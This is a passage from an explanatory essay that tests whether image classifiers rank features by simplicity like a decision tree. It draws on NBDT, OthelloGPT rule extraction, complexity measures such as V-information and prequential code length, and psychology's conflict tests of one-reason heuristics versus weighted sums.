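*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the network's last layer with a decision tree. It builds the tree by grouping labels that the trained network scores using similar weights. The first question might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one might separate cats from dogs. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the resulting model reached 94.82 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.97 per cent for the original network.

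This near-tie is weak evidence that the original network was a tree, because Wan and colleagues encouraged the tree structure by training their models with an extra objective that rewards correct choices along the path. Unlike Du's order, theirs runs from broad groups of labels to narrow ones, and the first question comes only after all the earlier layers have processed the image.

Their tree doesn't strictly exclude classes either. It multiplies the probabilities along each path and picks the leaf with the highest product. Suppose the first question gives "animal" 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45. If the animal branch splits evenly between cat and dog, each gets 0.275. If the vehicle branch gives "truck" 0.9, truck gets 0.405 and wins, even though "animal" had the higher probability at the first question. A strict tree would have excluded truck at that point. Wan and colleagues found that running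 a classic tree on the network's features lowered accuracy by up to 11 per cent.

All of these methods need a way to find the tree, which can take a very long time using only examples or a network's answers. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes a faster algorithm that also uses the network's internal representation. Its running time grows only polynomially, assuming the network encodes the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear form. That assumption includes part of what Du needs to test, and it leaves open whether the network uses those steps in the tree's order.

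### When a tree produces the labels

Another approach is to label data with a known tree and test whether a network trained on that data learns the tree's questions. *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function* (Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) does this with oblique trees that are unusually hard to discover. Each question in these trees leaves equal numbers of positive and negative examples on both sides, so the answer to the first question alone doesn't help predict the label. Standard tree-building algorithms choose the question that gives the largest immediate improvement, so they have no basis for selecting this one.

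To make the learned questions visible, Banerjee and colleagues designed a network in which every unit's on-off boundary is a single flat surface, even in the later layers. In a typical experiment, the inputs had 100 numbers each, the tree had 15 questions and the network had 80 boundaries. Before training, the closest boundary to any of the tree's questions was 1.17 away, compared with a distance of about 1.4 between two randomly chosen boundaries. After training, every question had a boundary within about 0.1 of it, and 13 of the 80 boundaries were within 0.3 of the first question.

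Banerjee and colleagues used this clustering to rebuild the tree. They took the centre of the largest cluster as the first question, split the data by it, trained a new network on each half and repeated the process. The table compares the accuracy of the rebuilt tree with that of an ordinary ReLU network and of CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, on three datasets with different numbers of inputs.

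| Numbers per input | Rebuilt tree (%) | ReLU network (%) | CART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 57.3 |
| 100 | 88.2 | 82.3 | 54.5 |
| 500 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 51.5 |

The method works well in the two smaller cases and mostly fails with 500 numbers per input, where the best model of any kind reached only 65.1 per cent. The successes show that gradient-based training can find a tree's questions when the labels depend on them, including a first question that is useless on its own.

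They don't show that training puts simple features first. All 15 questions compare a weighted sum with a threshold, so none is obviously simpler than another. The first question probably attracted more boundaries because it affects every example, whereas a later question affects only the examples in its branch. The tree was also already in the labels. In Du's main dataset, by contrast, a network could fit the labels from the photograph alone, so a tree that starts with the digit must come from the training process or the network's design.

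### Rules inside a larger model

Fitting a tree to one part of a network can work better than fitting one to the whole. A well-studied example is OthelloGPT, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 25 million weights that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It learned only from sequences of moves, with no description of the board or the rules. Earlier researchers found units in it that follow recognisable rules. One unit responds when a player has just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

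Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such units automatically. For each unit, they fitted a tree with at most four questions on any path to predict the unit's activity from the board state and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer, the tree explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity. The trees also predicted activity better than weighted sums of a few board features did, which suggests that these units respond to combinations of conditions.

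When Singh and colleagues replaced the units' activity with the trees' predictions, the model still predicted legal moves accurately, while removing the units sharply reduced its accuracy. They also switched off the units that respond to one particular pattern that makes a move legal. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of cases when that pattern made the move legal, compared with 7.9 per cent when a different pattern did. The units clearly matter for their own patterns, but in most cases other parts of the model kept the move's probability above a tenth of its original value.

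Fitting a decision tree to each unit does not produce a decision tree for the whole model. Hundreds of these units operate in parallel in the same layer, and the model combines their outputs. The fit does not show that one unit's output determines which other units affect the prediction. More than half of the units in that layer also fell below the 70 per cent mark, perhaps because they depend on longer chains of conditions or on quantities that vary smoothly.

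Language models contain similar rules. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied the attention layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model. These layers carry information from one word to another. Under a typical rule, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. About 100 such rules were enough to describe most of the features they examined, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it contrasted the passages that activated a feature most strongly with passages that did not activate it at all.

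Some of the rules Friedman and colleagues found look like exclusion in a decision tree. For instance, one rule makes "English" less likely if the city is Montreal. In a strict tree, the exclusion would be final, but here other rules can outweigh it. The researchers also found a few cases in which the result depends on whether one pattern occurs more often than another.

### High fidelity on familiar inputs

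Fidelity depends on which inputs the test includes, and Du's training set shows how badly a poor choice of inputs can mislead. If neither makes errors of its own, the digit-first tree and a model that looks only at the photograph agree on every pairing that occurs in training and disagree on every new one, such as a dog with digit 1.

The same comparison can include Du's trained network, using the scores Du reports for it:

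| Pairings tested | Tree and photograph-only model agree (%) | Tree and Du's network agree (%) | Photograph-only model and Du's network agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | about 99 | about 99 |
| New | 0 | about 95 | about 0 |
| All eight | 50 | about 97 | about 49 |

Both models describe Du's network almost perfectly on familiar pairings, but the new pairings immediately show which description is correct. A larger test set of familiar pairings would not show this, even if its images were held back from training.

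A method that generates its own inputs can test unusual combinations of features. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so if its features were the digit and the kind of object, it would produce dogs with a 1 as readily as dogs with a 2. The network's answers to these inputs could reveal which feature takes priority. But Craven and Shavlik calculated their fidelity scores on ordinary test examples, so such scores would not show whether the tree matches the network on unusual combinations.

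The problem also arises when researchers simplify a network's internal calculations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket. They then simplified the information one attention layer uses to determine which earlier brackets to attend to. When they kept only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original model's predictions were still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed from them considerably.

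The error can also go the other way. A simplified model whose attention layer used only the single highest-scoring bracket did slightly better than the original on sequences with deeper nesting than in training. Someone who studied the simplified model would have expected the original to handle deep nesting better than it did.

There was a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. For words that had appeared earlier in the same function, simplifying one attention component reduced agreement with the original model to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on other programming languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs do not always expose a difference.

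One explanation they offer is that a simplification fitted to ordinary data keeps the strongest internal signals and loses weaker ones that matter only in unusual cases. Fitting it to unusual inputs as well might narrow the gap. For a tree that imitates Du's network, this would mean including images of dogs with digit 1 in both the set used to fit the tree and a separate set used to measure its fidelity.

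## What makes one feature simpler than another

An image of a dog with the digit 1 can show which feature takes priority, but not whether it takes priority because it is simpler. To test that, we need to rank the features by simplicity before seeing the network's predictions. Du partly infers the ranking from those predictions. In an appendix, Du concludes that digits are strictly simpler than photographs because digits consistently take priority, and ranks patches as simpler than digits on the same kind of evidence. If "simpler" only means "takes priority", the claim that simpler features take priority is true by definition.

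Du's inference is only partly circular, because the order found in pairs of features also held when Du combined all three. But that order might reflect the features' contrast or the number of pixels they cover, rather than their complexity. Intuition is enough for easy cases, such as comparing a white corner with a dog, but not for Du's corrupted photographs. Researchers have proposed several measures of complexity that do not depend on which feature the network relied on.

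### Straight pieces and waves

Shah and colleagues define a feature's complexity, as summarised in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), as the smallest number of linear pieces in a boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. Suppose the feature is a single number. If cats have positive values and dogs have negative ones, one threshold separates them. If dogs have values near 0 and cats near −1 or 1, we need two thresholds. Du's patches are simple by this measure, because comparing the brightness of two pixels distinguishes a white upper-left corner from a white lower-right one. Nobody knows the number for cats and dogs in photographs, and Paren notes that it is hard to obtain outside toy data.

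In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) consider data in which one coordinate separates two classes with a single threshold, while every other coordinate has examples of one class on both sides of an example of the other. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer learns to use only the single-threshold coordinate, no matter how many of the others would also suffice. They define simplicity bias as dependence on a few directions in the input. To test for it, they combine the components along those directions from one example with everything else from a second, and check whether the output still matches the first example's. Because this definition describes a trained network, it cannot be used to rank two features before training.

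Another approach measures how rapidly a function's output varies. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluate a network on a regular grid of inputs and split its output into waves of different frequencies. The complexity is the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave:

C = Σₖ aₖk / Σₖ aₖ

where aₖ is the size of the wave with frequency k. A function made of a wave of size 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of size 1 at frequency 5 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 2. If we swap the two sizes, the score rises to 4.

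Frequency here means how quickly the output changes as the input changes, not how much fine detail the picture has. A white corner has sharp edges, which are high-frequency detail, but a function that detects the corner from two pixels varies smoothly with their values.

A regular grid is impractical for images, which have thousands of input values. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore blend one training image gradually into another and add up the absolute changes in the output along the way to get the total variation. Outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give a total of 3, while outputs of 0, 3, 0 and 3 give 9.

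Total variation has a weakness as a measure for classifiers, because doubling every logit doubles it without changing any label. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, show more generally that measures of this type can score a simple function with large outputs as if it were complex. For their own measure, they blend the coarse and the fine detail of two images separately, then divide the model's sensitivity to coarse detail by its sensitivity to fine detail. They tested it by making the activation function progressively smoother in one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while total variation, adjusted for the distance between the images, barely changed. They conclude that their measure is more informative, but this follows only if smoothing makes the function simpler, which the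 measures were supposed to establish.

Frequency and total variation describe a whole function. To apply them to a feature, we would train a network on that feature alone and then measure the function it learned.

### Counting bits

Artificial features allow an exact ranking. Paren uses parity, which is whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd:

g(x) = (h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + h_d x_d) mod 2

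The input x has d bits, and h marks the ones that affect the answer, about half of them. For example, suppose d is 4 and h marks the first and third bits. The input 1101 has a single 1 in those positions, so the answer is 1.

The network has to learn which bits determine the label. This is difficult because changing any one of them reverses the label, and for random inputs, knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict it. There are 6 possible choices of h for 4 bits, 252 for 10 bits and 184,756 for 20 bits. The length d therefore ranks the features before training. Paren can also reverse the label in a fixed share of examples, which makes a feature less predictive without lengthening its rule. However, bit length only ranks parities against other parities, so it can't be used to compare a digit with a photograph.

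### What a limited reader can extract

For images, we can measure how simple a feature is by how easily it can be read from an untrained network. We give the network random weights, record its activations for a set of images, and fit a linear probe that predicts the feature from those activations. If the probe identifies the background colour in 99 per cent of new images but the animal in only 60 per cent, colour is the simpler feature for that network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen with pairs of equally predictive features. The trained networks usually favoured the feature that had been easier to read before training.

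V-information makes the idea of a limited reader precise. Ordinary information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. Fel, Béthune and colleagues give the example of an encrypted image in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. Anyone with the key can recover the picture, so the ordinary measure gives the same value before and after encryption. But the encrypted image would be much harder for a model without the key to use.

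V-information restricts the reader to a chosen family of models, V, such as all linear probes. For an input x and a feature z it is

I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

Here H_V(z) is the lowest average loss that any model in V can reach without seeing x, where the loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the true value of z. H_V(z | x) is the lowest average loss after seeing x. If z has two equally likely values, the loss without the image is 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives the true value a probability of 0.9 on every image, the loss falls to about 0.15 bits, so the V-information is about 0.85 bits. For an encrypted image, the V-information would be close to zero.

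Fel and colleagues turn this into a complexity score by applying linear probes to each of a network's n layers:

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ_ℓ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z)

where f_ℓ(x) stands for the activations in layer ℓ. Suppose that a network has ten layers and that we scale the information so that a perfectly readable feature has a value of 1. A feature that the probes can read perfectly at every layer scores 0, and one that they can read only at the last layer scores 0.9. The score assumes that each layer makes the feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. If an early layer stores the feature in another form that helps later layers, the score is too high.

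Calculating this score on the network whose preferences we want to explain would also be a mistake. Fel and colleagues found that, in a network trained on ordinary photographs, the features that mattered most to its decisions became readable at earlier layers as training went on. The digit might therefore score as simple in Du's trained network partly because the network had come to rely on it, and the explanation would again be circular.

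### The cost of learning a feature

Prequential coding measures complexity by how much data a model needs before it can use a feature. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) explain it in *What they do when in doubt* with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They start with identical copies of an untrained model. Alice encodes each label using the model's predictions, so a label that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability one half takes 1 bit, and a label with probability one eighth takes 3. Once Bob has decoded the label, both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical and the next label tends to take fewer bits.

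The total cost for N labels is

L = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model trained on the labels before the i-th. Some of this cost never goes away, because even the final model, p_N, makes uncertain predictions. Marty and colleagues subtract that part. What remains is the excess loss, the extra bits paid while the model was still learning:

complexity ≈ Σᵢ [−log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

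On a graph of loss against the number of examples, this is the area between the curve and its final level. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so Marty and colleagues use each model for a whole block of labels before retraining, and they make later blocks larger.

In an example with invented numbers, two models predict whether an image belongs to Du's first pair of classes (automobile or cat) or the second (dog or truck). One model uses only the digit, and the other uses only the photograph. The digit model's final loss averages 0.1 bits per label, and the photograph model's averages 0.4.

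| Labels sent | Labels already used for training | Digit: loss | Digit: excess bits | Photograph: loss | Photograph: excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 90 | 1.0 | 60 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.9 | 50 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 60 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | | 110 | | 210 |

In the first row, for example, the digit's excess is 100 × (1.0 − 0.1) = 90 bits. The digit takes 110 bits in total and the photograph takes 210, so the digit is simpler for this model. The photograph's higher final loss doesn't count towards its complexity, because final loss reflects how well a feature predicts the answer once the model has learned that feature.

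The measure badly underestimates a feature's complexity if the data runs out before the model finishes learning the feature. If we had stopped after 400 labels and taken 0.7 as the final loss for the photograph, its excess would have been only 30 + 20 = 50 bits, less than half the digit's 110. A feature that the model never learned would have no excess loss and would appear perfectly simple.

This happened in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), which uses a similar calculation for probes to compare language models trained on different amounts of text. The part of the result that corresponds to excess loss was generally lowest for models trained on no text, because the probes could barely learn the features from them. Reports of excess loss should therefore also show that the loss curve has levelled off below the loss from guessing.

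Description length is still more informative than a probe's accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that probes can reach similar accuracy on real linguistic labels and on random ones. Description length also reflects the effort needed to reach that accuracy. The drawback is computing time, since every point on the curve requires training a model from scratch. Marty and colleagues kept to small networks and a yes-or-no question about digits for this reason.

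### Availability

Availability is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, regardless of how well it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues introduced the term because predictivity alone could not explain why networks sometimes rely on the less predictive of two features. An earlier measure of a feature's "strength" had combined availability and predictivity, so it could not show which one led a network to rely on a feature.

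Hermann and colleagues choose two properties in advance to represent a feature's availability, and vary them directly. Amplification is how strongly the feature appears in the input, for example because it has larger values or many copies. Nesting is the number of random transformation layers applied to the feature before it reaches the network, which the network must in effect undo. Choosing these properties in advance avoids a circular definition. If a feature counted as available whenever a network used it more than its predictivity justified, networks would favour available features by definition.

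One of their tests used pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label. Enlarging the circle made it more available, and a ResNet-18 relied on it more, even when the square was the better predictor. But the rule connecting the circle's colour to the label is equally complex at any size. Availability therefore depends on more than simplicity, so "most available first" is a different claim from "simplest first". Size alone is unlikely to explain Du's main result, because the photograph fills three of the four channels and the digit only part of one. Contrast might contribute, since a digit's strokes are white on black.

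Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for how predictivity and availability trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In a linear network, amplification doesn't affect which feature the network favours. A ReLU network favours the feature with the larger value of aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. For example, it favours a feature with a = 3 and μ = 1, which predicts the label 84 per cent of the time, over one with a = 1 and μ = 2, which predicts it 98 per cent of the time. Reducing the first feature's amplification to 1.5 makes the network favour the second. The derivation relies on several approximations and doesn't cover deep networks like Du's, but the formula accounts for both predictivity and availability, whereas Du's ranking uses simplicity alone.

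### When the ranking changes

Paren expects most of these measures to agree outside specially constructed cases, because each reflects the amount of information needed to describe a function. Teney and colleagues found some support for this in 2024. Average frequency in random networks with two inputs correlated closely with the order of the polynomials needed to approximate the output and with how well a standard algorithm could compress it. All three measures describe variation in the output, however, so their agreement is little evidence about measures based on probes or on how hard a feature is to learn.

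Parity, one of the constructed cases, is simple by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. A short program can compute the parity of 10 out of 20 input bits, and specifying which 10 count adds only about 18 bits to its length. But the output changes whenever one of those 10 bits changes, and the function is hard for networks to learn.

A larger difficulty is that some measures of simplicity depend on the network and others do not. Suppose we rearrange the pixels of every photograph in the same way. A multilayer perceptron that starts with random weights should learn the scrambled photographs as quickly as the originals. ResNet-18 should need more data, because the scrambling destroys the local patterns that its filters detect. The prequential code length would therefore rise for ResNet-18 but not for the perceptron, while the number of linear pieces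 would stay the same.

Experiments confirm that changing the architecture can reverse a preference. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained models on four sequences such as *aaaabaaaa*, with the answer *b*. Both "give the middle symbol" and "give the fifth symbol" fit all four. The two rules give different answers on longer sequences, such as *aaaaabaaaaa*, where the middle symbol is *b* and the fifth is *a*. The table gives the description length of continuing with each rule, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

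| Architecture | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 202.64 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | 4.84 | 35.04 |

Each model had already trained on the four ambiguous sequences, so these numbers partly reflect the bias it had learned and are not independent measures of complexity. They do show that no single ranking of the two rules can predict what both architectures will do.

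Paren also found that transformers did better than multilayer perceptrons on noisy parities but did poorly on long ones, where multilayer perceptrons kept improving with more data. Architecture may not fully explain these results, because at the same width setting the transformers had about 35 times as many weights, and Paren trained them with different settings.

Changing only the activation function, which is applied at each unit, can also change which feature a network uses. Teney and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images of digits next to a band of colour, where both the digit and the colour predicted the label. For activation functions such as the sine, they multiplied each unit's input by a constant. The networks learned the colour more easily when the constant was small, and the digit more easily when it was medium. ReLU networks, by contrast, keep their bias towards simple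 functions whatever the size of their weights.

In 2025, Teney and colleagues searched for activation functions that would favour a chosen feature. They used images that combined a digit and a photograph, both of which predicted the label. A standard ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy from the photograph alone was no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. A learned activation function shifted the network towards the photograph, but with enough further training the network again relied mainly on the digit, the simpler feature. A test that stopped training early could therefore rank the features differently from one that ran to the end.

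Whether these results contradict Du's claim depends on how simplicity is measured. If simplicity is a fixed property of the feature, a network that puts the photograph first is a counterexample. If simplicity is relative to a particular network, the new activation function may have made the photograph simpler, and we would have to measure it again to find out. Du repeated the experiments on a multilayer perceptron, but it uses ReLU units, as ResNet-18 does, so the comparison cannot show whether the pattern depends on ReLU.

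Pretraining, which is earlier training on other data, can also change the ranking. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already partly learned complex features, so it needs fewer new examples to use them. The comparison of language models in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* fits this idea, since grammatical features became easier to extract after less pretraining than other features did. A feature's position in the ranking could therefore depend on how much text the model was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that a feature's influence on a model's decisions could be predicted from how extractable it was after pretraining and the evidence for it in the later training data.

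### A rule for a fair test

A fair test should measure the complexity of each feature alone before anyone trains a network on the combination. Both steps should use the same architecture, activation function, training method and any pretraining, since each of these can affect the order of the features.

Marty and colleagues isolate a feature without changing the format of the input by shuffling the other features at random across the training examples, so that only one still predicts the label. For Du's main dataset, this would mean training one set of networks on images with shuffled photographs and another on images with shuffled digits. Both sets should be trained on the split that the digit determines in the tree, with automobiles and cats in one group and dogs and trucks in the other. If one set instead had to recognise two digits and the other had to tell four kinds of object apart,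 the photograph would look more complex partly because its task had more answers.

Du trained a network on the photographs alone but reports only its final accuracy, which does not show how much data the network needed. The prequential cost would show this, as long as the loss had levelled off. If Du's claim is right, the feature with the lower cost should come first in the tree. If the network consistently used the feature with the higher cost to exclude labels, the claim would be false for that pair of features and that architecture.

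## How a decision tree differs from a weighted sum of evidence

If Du is right, we can tell which feature should take priority by measuring complexity, but not how it takes priority. A simple feature might exclude labels, as in a tree, or it might just outweigh the other evidence, as in a weighted sum. In a weighted sum, the main alternative to the tree, every feature adds evidence for each label, and the model predicts the label with the largest total. With suitable weights, a weighted sum predicts exactly the same labels as the tree on Du's main dataset.

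### Adding evidence instead of excluding labels

For an image with digit s and photograph c, a weighted sum gives label y the logit

z_y = d(s, y) + e(c, y)

where d is the digit's contribution and e is the photograph's. Suppose the digit adds 10 to each of the two labels it accompanied in training. The photograph adds 5 to its own class, 3 to the other class of the same kind (vehicle or animal) and nothing to the rest. With digit 1, the totals are:

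| Photograph | Automobile | Cat | Dog | Truck | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 15 | 10 | 0 | 3 | automobile |
| Cat | 10 | 15 | 3 | 0 | cat |
| Dog | 10 | 13 | 5 | 0 | cat |
| Truck | 13 | 10 | 0 | 5 | automobile |

Digit 2 works the same way in reverse, so the weighted sum agrees with the tree on all eight pairings. But the sum never rules out "dog" for a dog photograph with a 1, because "dog" still gets 5 points and loses only because "cat" gets 13. A dog photograph favours "dog" over "cat" by only 2 points, so the labels would stay the same if the digit's weight were reduced to any value above 2.

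The last layer alone doesn't show whether a neural network's predictions are a weighted sum of evidence from separate features. It computes each logit by adding up weighted activations, but one of those activations might be active only for a particular combination of digit and animal.

There is also a statistical reason to expect weighing. Katsikopoulos and Martignon, in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, consider how to judge which of two objects scores higher on some measure. When the cues are independent given the true scores, the best rule is a linear one equivalent to naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each cue separately. The corresponding rule for labels is

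log p(y | s, c) = log p(y) + log p(s | y) + log p(c | y) + constant

Every cat in Du's training images has a 1, so among cats the digit carries no information about the photograph, and the condition holds. No dog has a 1, so log p(1 | dog) is minus infinity, and no photograph can outweigh it. The ideal weighted sum for these data is therefore a strict tree. If 1 in 100 dogs and 99 in 100 cats had a 1, the digit would add only log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, to the evidence for "cat" over "dog", and a sufficiently doglike photograph could outweigh that.

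A weighted sum can make the same decisions as a rule that considers one feature at a time. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, describes when this must happen. Suppose that each feature is 0 or 1 and each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as with 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. When two objects are compared, the most heavily weighted feature on which they differ always determines which one scores higher, because the smaller weights combined are not enough to reverse the result.

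Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 real datasets. In the versions with yes-or-no attributes, an average of 17 per cent of the fitted sums had weights of this kind. Yet the first attribute that distinguished two objects gave the same answer as the full sum in a median of 96 per cent of pairs. With the original numerical attributes, the median was 85 per cent. The tree's close agreement with Du's network is therefore not evidence against the network using a weighted sum.

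### Which question comes first

Even if the network does behave like a tree, the main dataset leaves the order of the questions open, as mentioned earlier, because its four labels are the four combinations of digit and kind:

| | Vehicle | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | automobile | cat |
| Digit 2 | truck | dog |

We can check the digit first and the kind second, or the reverse, and get the same label for every pairing. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call this predictive equivalence. In their simplest example, a tree answers "yes" only if two conditions both hold, and it can test either condition first. They also found that, among near-optimal trees for predicting whether people would accept a coupon, 136 trees on average represented only 55 different classifiers, even after trees with trivial redundancies were removed.

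*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast way to check whether two trees are equivalent, meaning that any input gets the same label from the path it follows in each tree. The digit-first and kind-first trees have four paths each, so there are 16 pairs of paths. A single image can follow both paths in only four of these pairs, and the labels match in all four.

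The main dataset shows that the digit overrides the difference between a cat and a dog, or between an automobile and a truck. It can't show that the digit overrides the difference between a vehicle and an animal, because each digit goes with one vehicle label and one animal label, so the digit never conflicts with that difference.

The word "overrides" also implies that the network can tell cats from dogs, which it might not have learned to do because the digit makes this unnecessary in training. The network can tell them apart at least in part. When Du retrained only the last layer, on images with every pairing, accuracy rose from 49.24 to 68.12 per cent. If the network had only recognised the kind and then guessed, accuracy would have stayed near 49 per cent.

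The dataset with three features is better evidence of priority. Du coupled the upper-left patch with digits 1 and 2, and the lower-right patch with 5 and 9. Each digit then went with two classes of photograph:

| Patch | Digit | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1 | airplane, automobile |
| Upper left | 2 | bird, cat |
| Lower right | 5 | deer, dog |
| Lower right | 9 | frog, horse |

Here digit 1 leaves only vehicles. If the photograph shows a dog, the digit and the kind conflict, which never happens in the main dataset. A tree that split on the kind before the digit would predict an animal, while one that split on the digit first would predict "airplane" or "automobile". The patch and the digit can also conflict. For example, the upper-left patch's branch contains neither of the labels that go with a 5. Du found that the patch came first, then the digit, then the photograph.

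The features also conflict more sharply in the dataset of half-inverted digits. In training, 0 to 4 were black on white and 5 to 9 were white on black. When the colours were reversed, the network mostly labelled 4s as 9s and 3s as 5s, and vice versa. Not every digit has such an obvious counterpart in the other group, but the network consistently chose one of the five labels paired with that background in training. The background therefore overrode large differences in shape as well as small ones, even though, as Du notes, a linear classifier can almost separate these digits.

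We could still build an equivalent tree with shape at the root, but it would usually need more questions. These results also don't rule out a weighted sum. If the patch were worth 40 points, the digit were worth 20 and the photograph were worth at most 5, the sum would produce the same priorities without excluding anything.

### How psychologists separate one reason from many

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people. The best-known one-reason rule is take-the-best, which *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same as in Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2012) illustrates with two Italian cities. To judge whether Milan or Modena has more inhabitants, a person checks cues from most to least valid and stops at the first one that distinguishes the cities. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer when it distinguishes the options. Milan is a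 state capital and Modena isn't, so the person picks Milan. Take-the-best ranks cues by something close to predictivity, whereas Du's tree ranks features by simplicity.

Researchers use conflict tests much like Du's to see whether someone follows such a rule. In an example from *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, people predicted which of two countries would have the higher gross domestic product. Four economic indicators favoured Country B, and a single, more predictive indicator favoured Country A. Take-the-best chooses A, while counting the indicators that favour each country gives B.

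But someone who chooses A may still have considered the other four indicators. Dummel (2016), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Heuristic Decision Making*, describes an alternative by Lee and Cummins in which people add up evidence one cue at a time until the total reaches a threshold. The best cue is enough to reach a low threshold, while a high one requires every cue, so the same process can produce both patterns of choice. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, also argue for a single process, based on an experiment with 128 people and 60 combinations of cues.

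A person saves effort by stopping early, but ResNet-18 runs every layer on every image, whether or not the digit has narrowed the options. Saving effort is therefore not a reason to expect a one-reason process in Du's network.

Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, developed tests that can reject a whole family of one-reason models at once. One of them tests priority dominance: if an attribute has priority and decides a choice, no change in the other attributes can reverse that choice. In the experiment, 238 students chose between gambles like these:

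| Choice | Safe gamble | Risky gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% chance of $98, otherwise $20 | 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing |
| Second | 10% chance of $22, otherwise $20 | 99% chance of $100, otherwise nothing |

The lowest prizes are the same in both choices, so someone who gives priority to the lowest prize and takes the safe gamble in the first choice should also take it in the second. After correcting for random errors, Birnbaum estimated that 93 per cent of the students preferred the safe gamble in the first choice and only 10 per cent in the second.

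This switch alone could mean that the highest prize had priority and that a $2 difference was too small to matter. Birnbaum therefore tested the highest prize and the probability in the same way. Of the 119 students who answered consistently when they repeated all the choices, 96 made exactly the choices predicted by a model that weighs prizes and probabilities. Only 15 made choices that fitted any of 480 versions of the one-reason model.

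The experiment worked because Birnbaum used the weighing model's numbers to find choices for which the two accounts made different predictions. Tests of networks need the same precaution. In the example with 10 points for the digit, the evidence from a dog photograph would have to be more than five times as strong to outweigh a digit at full strength. A test that used only ordinary photographs would therefore find no reversals, whichever account was right.

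### Fading the digit

Weakening the digit makes a reversal easier to find. Let k be the digit's strength, from 1 for a normal digit to 0 for a blank, and let t multiply the photograph's evidence. For a photograph of a dog with the digit 1, the weighted sum is 10k + 3t for "cat" and 5t for "dog". The prediction switches to "dog" when k falls below t/5, so stronger evidence from the photograph can outweigh a stronger digit.

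A strict tree has a fixed cut-off instead. If its first question is whether the image contains a 1, then at some strength the answer becomes "no" and the prediction changes to "dog". The cut-off does not depend on t, because the tree hasn't used the photograph yet.

Birnbaum's test of attribute integration suggests a version that needs only four conditions. It combines two changes that are too small to reverse a choice separately:

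| Digit strength k | Photograph t | Cat | Dog | Weighted sum predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 5 | cat |
| 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | cat |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 10 | cat |
| 0.3 | 2 | 9 | 10 | dog |

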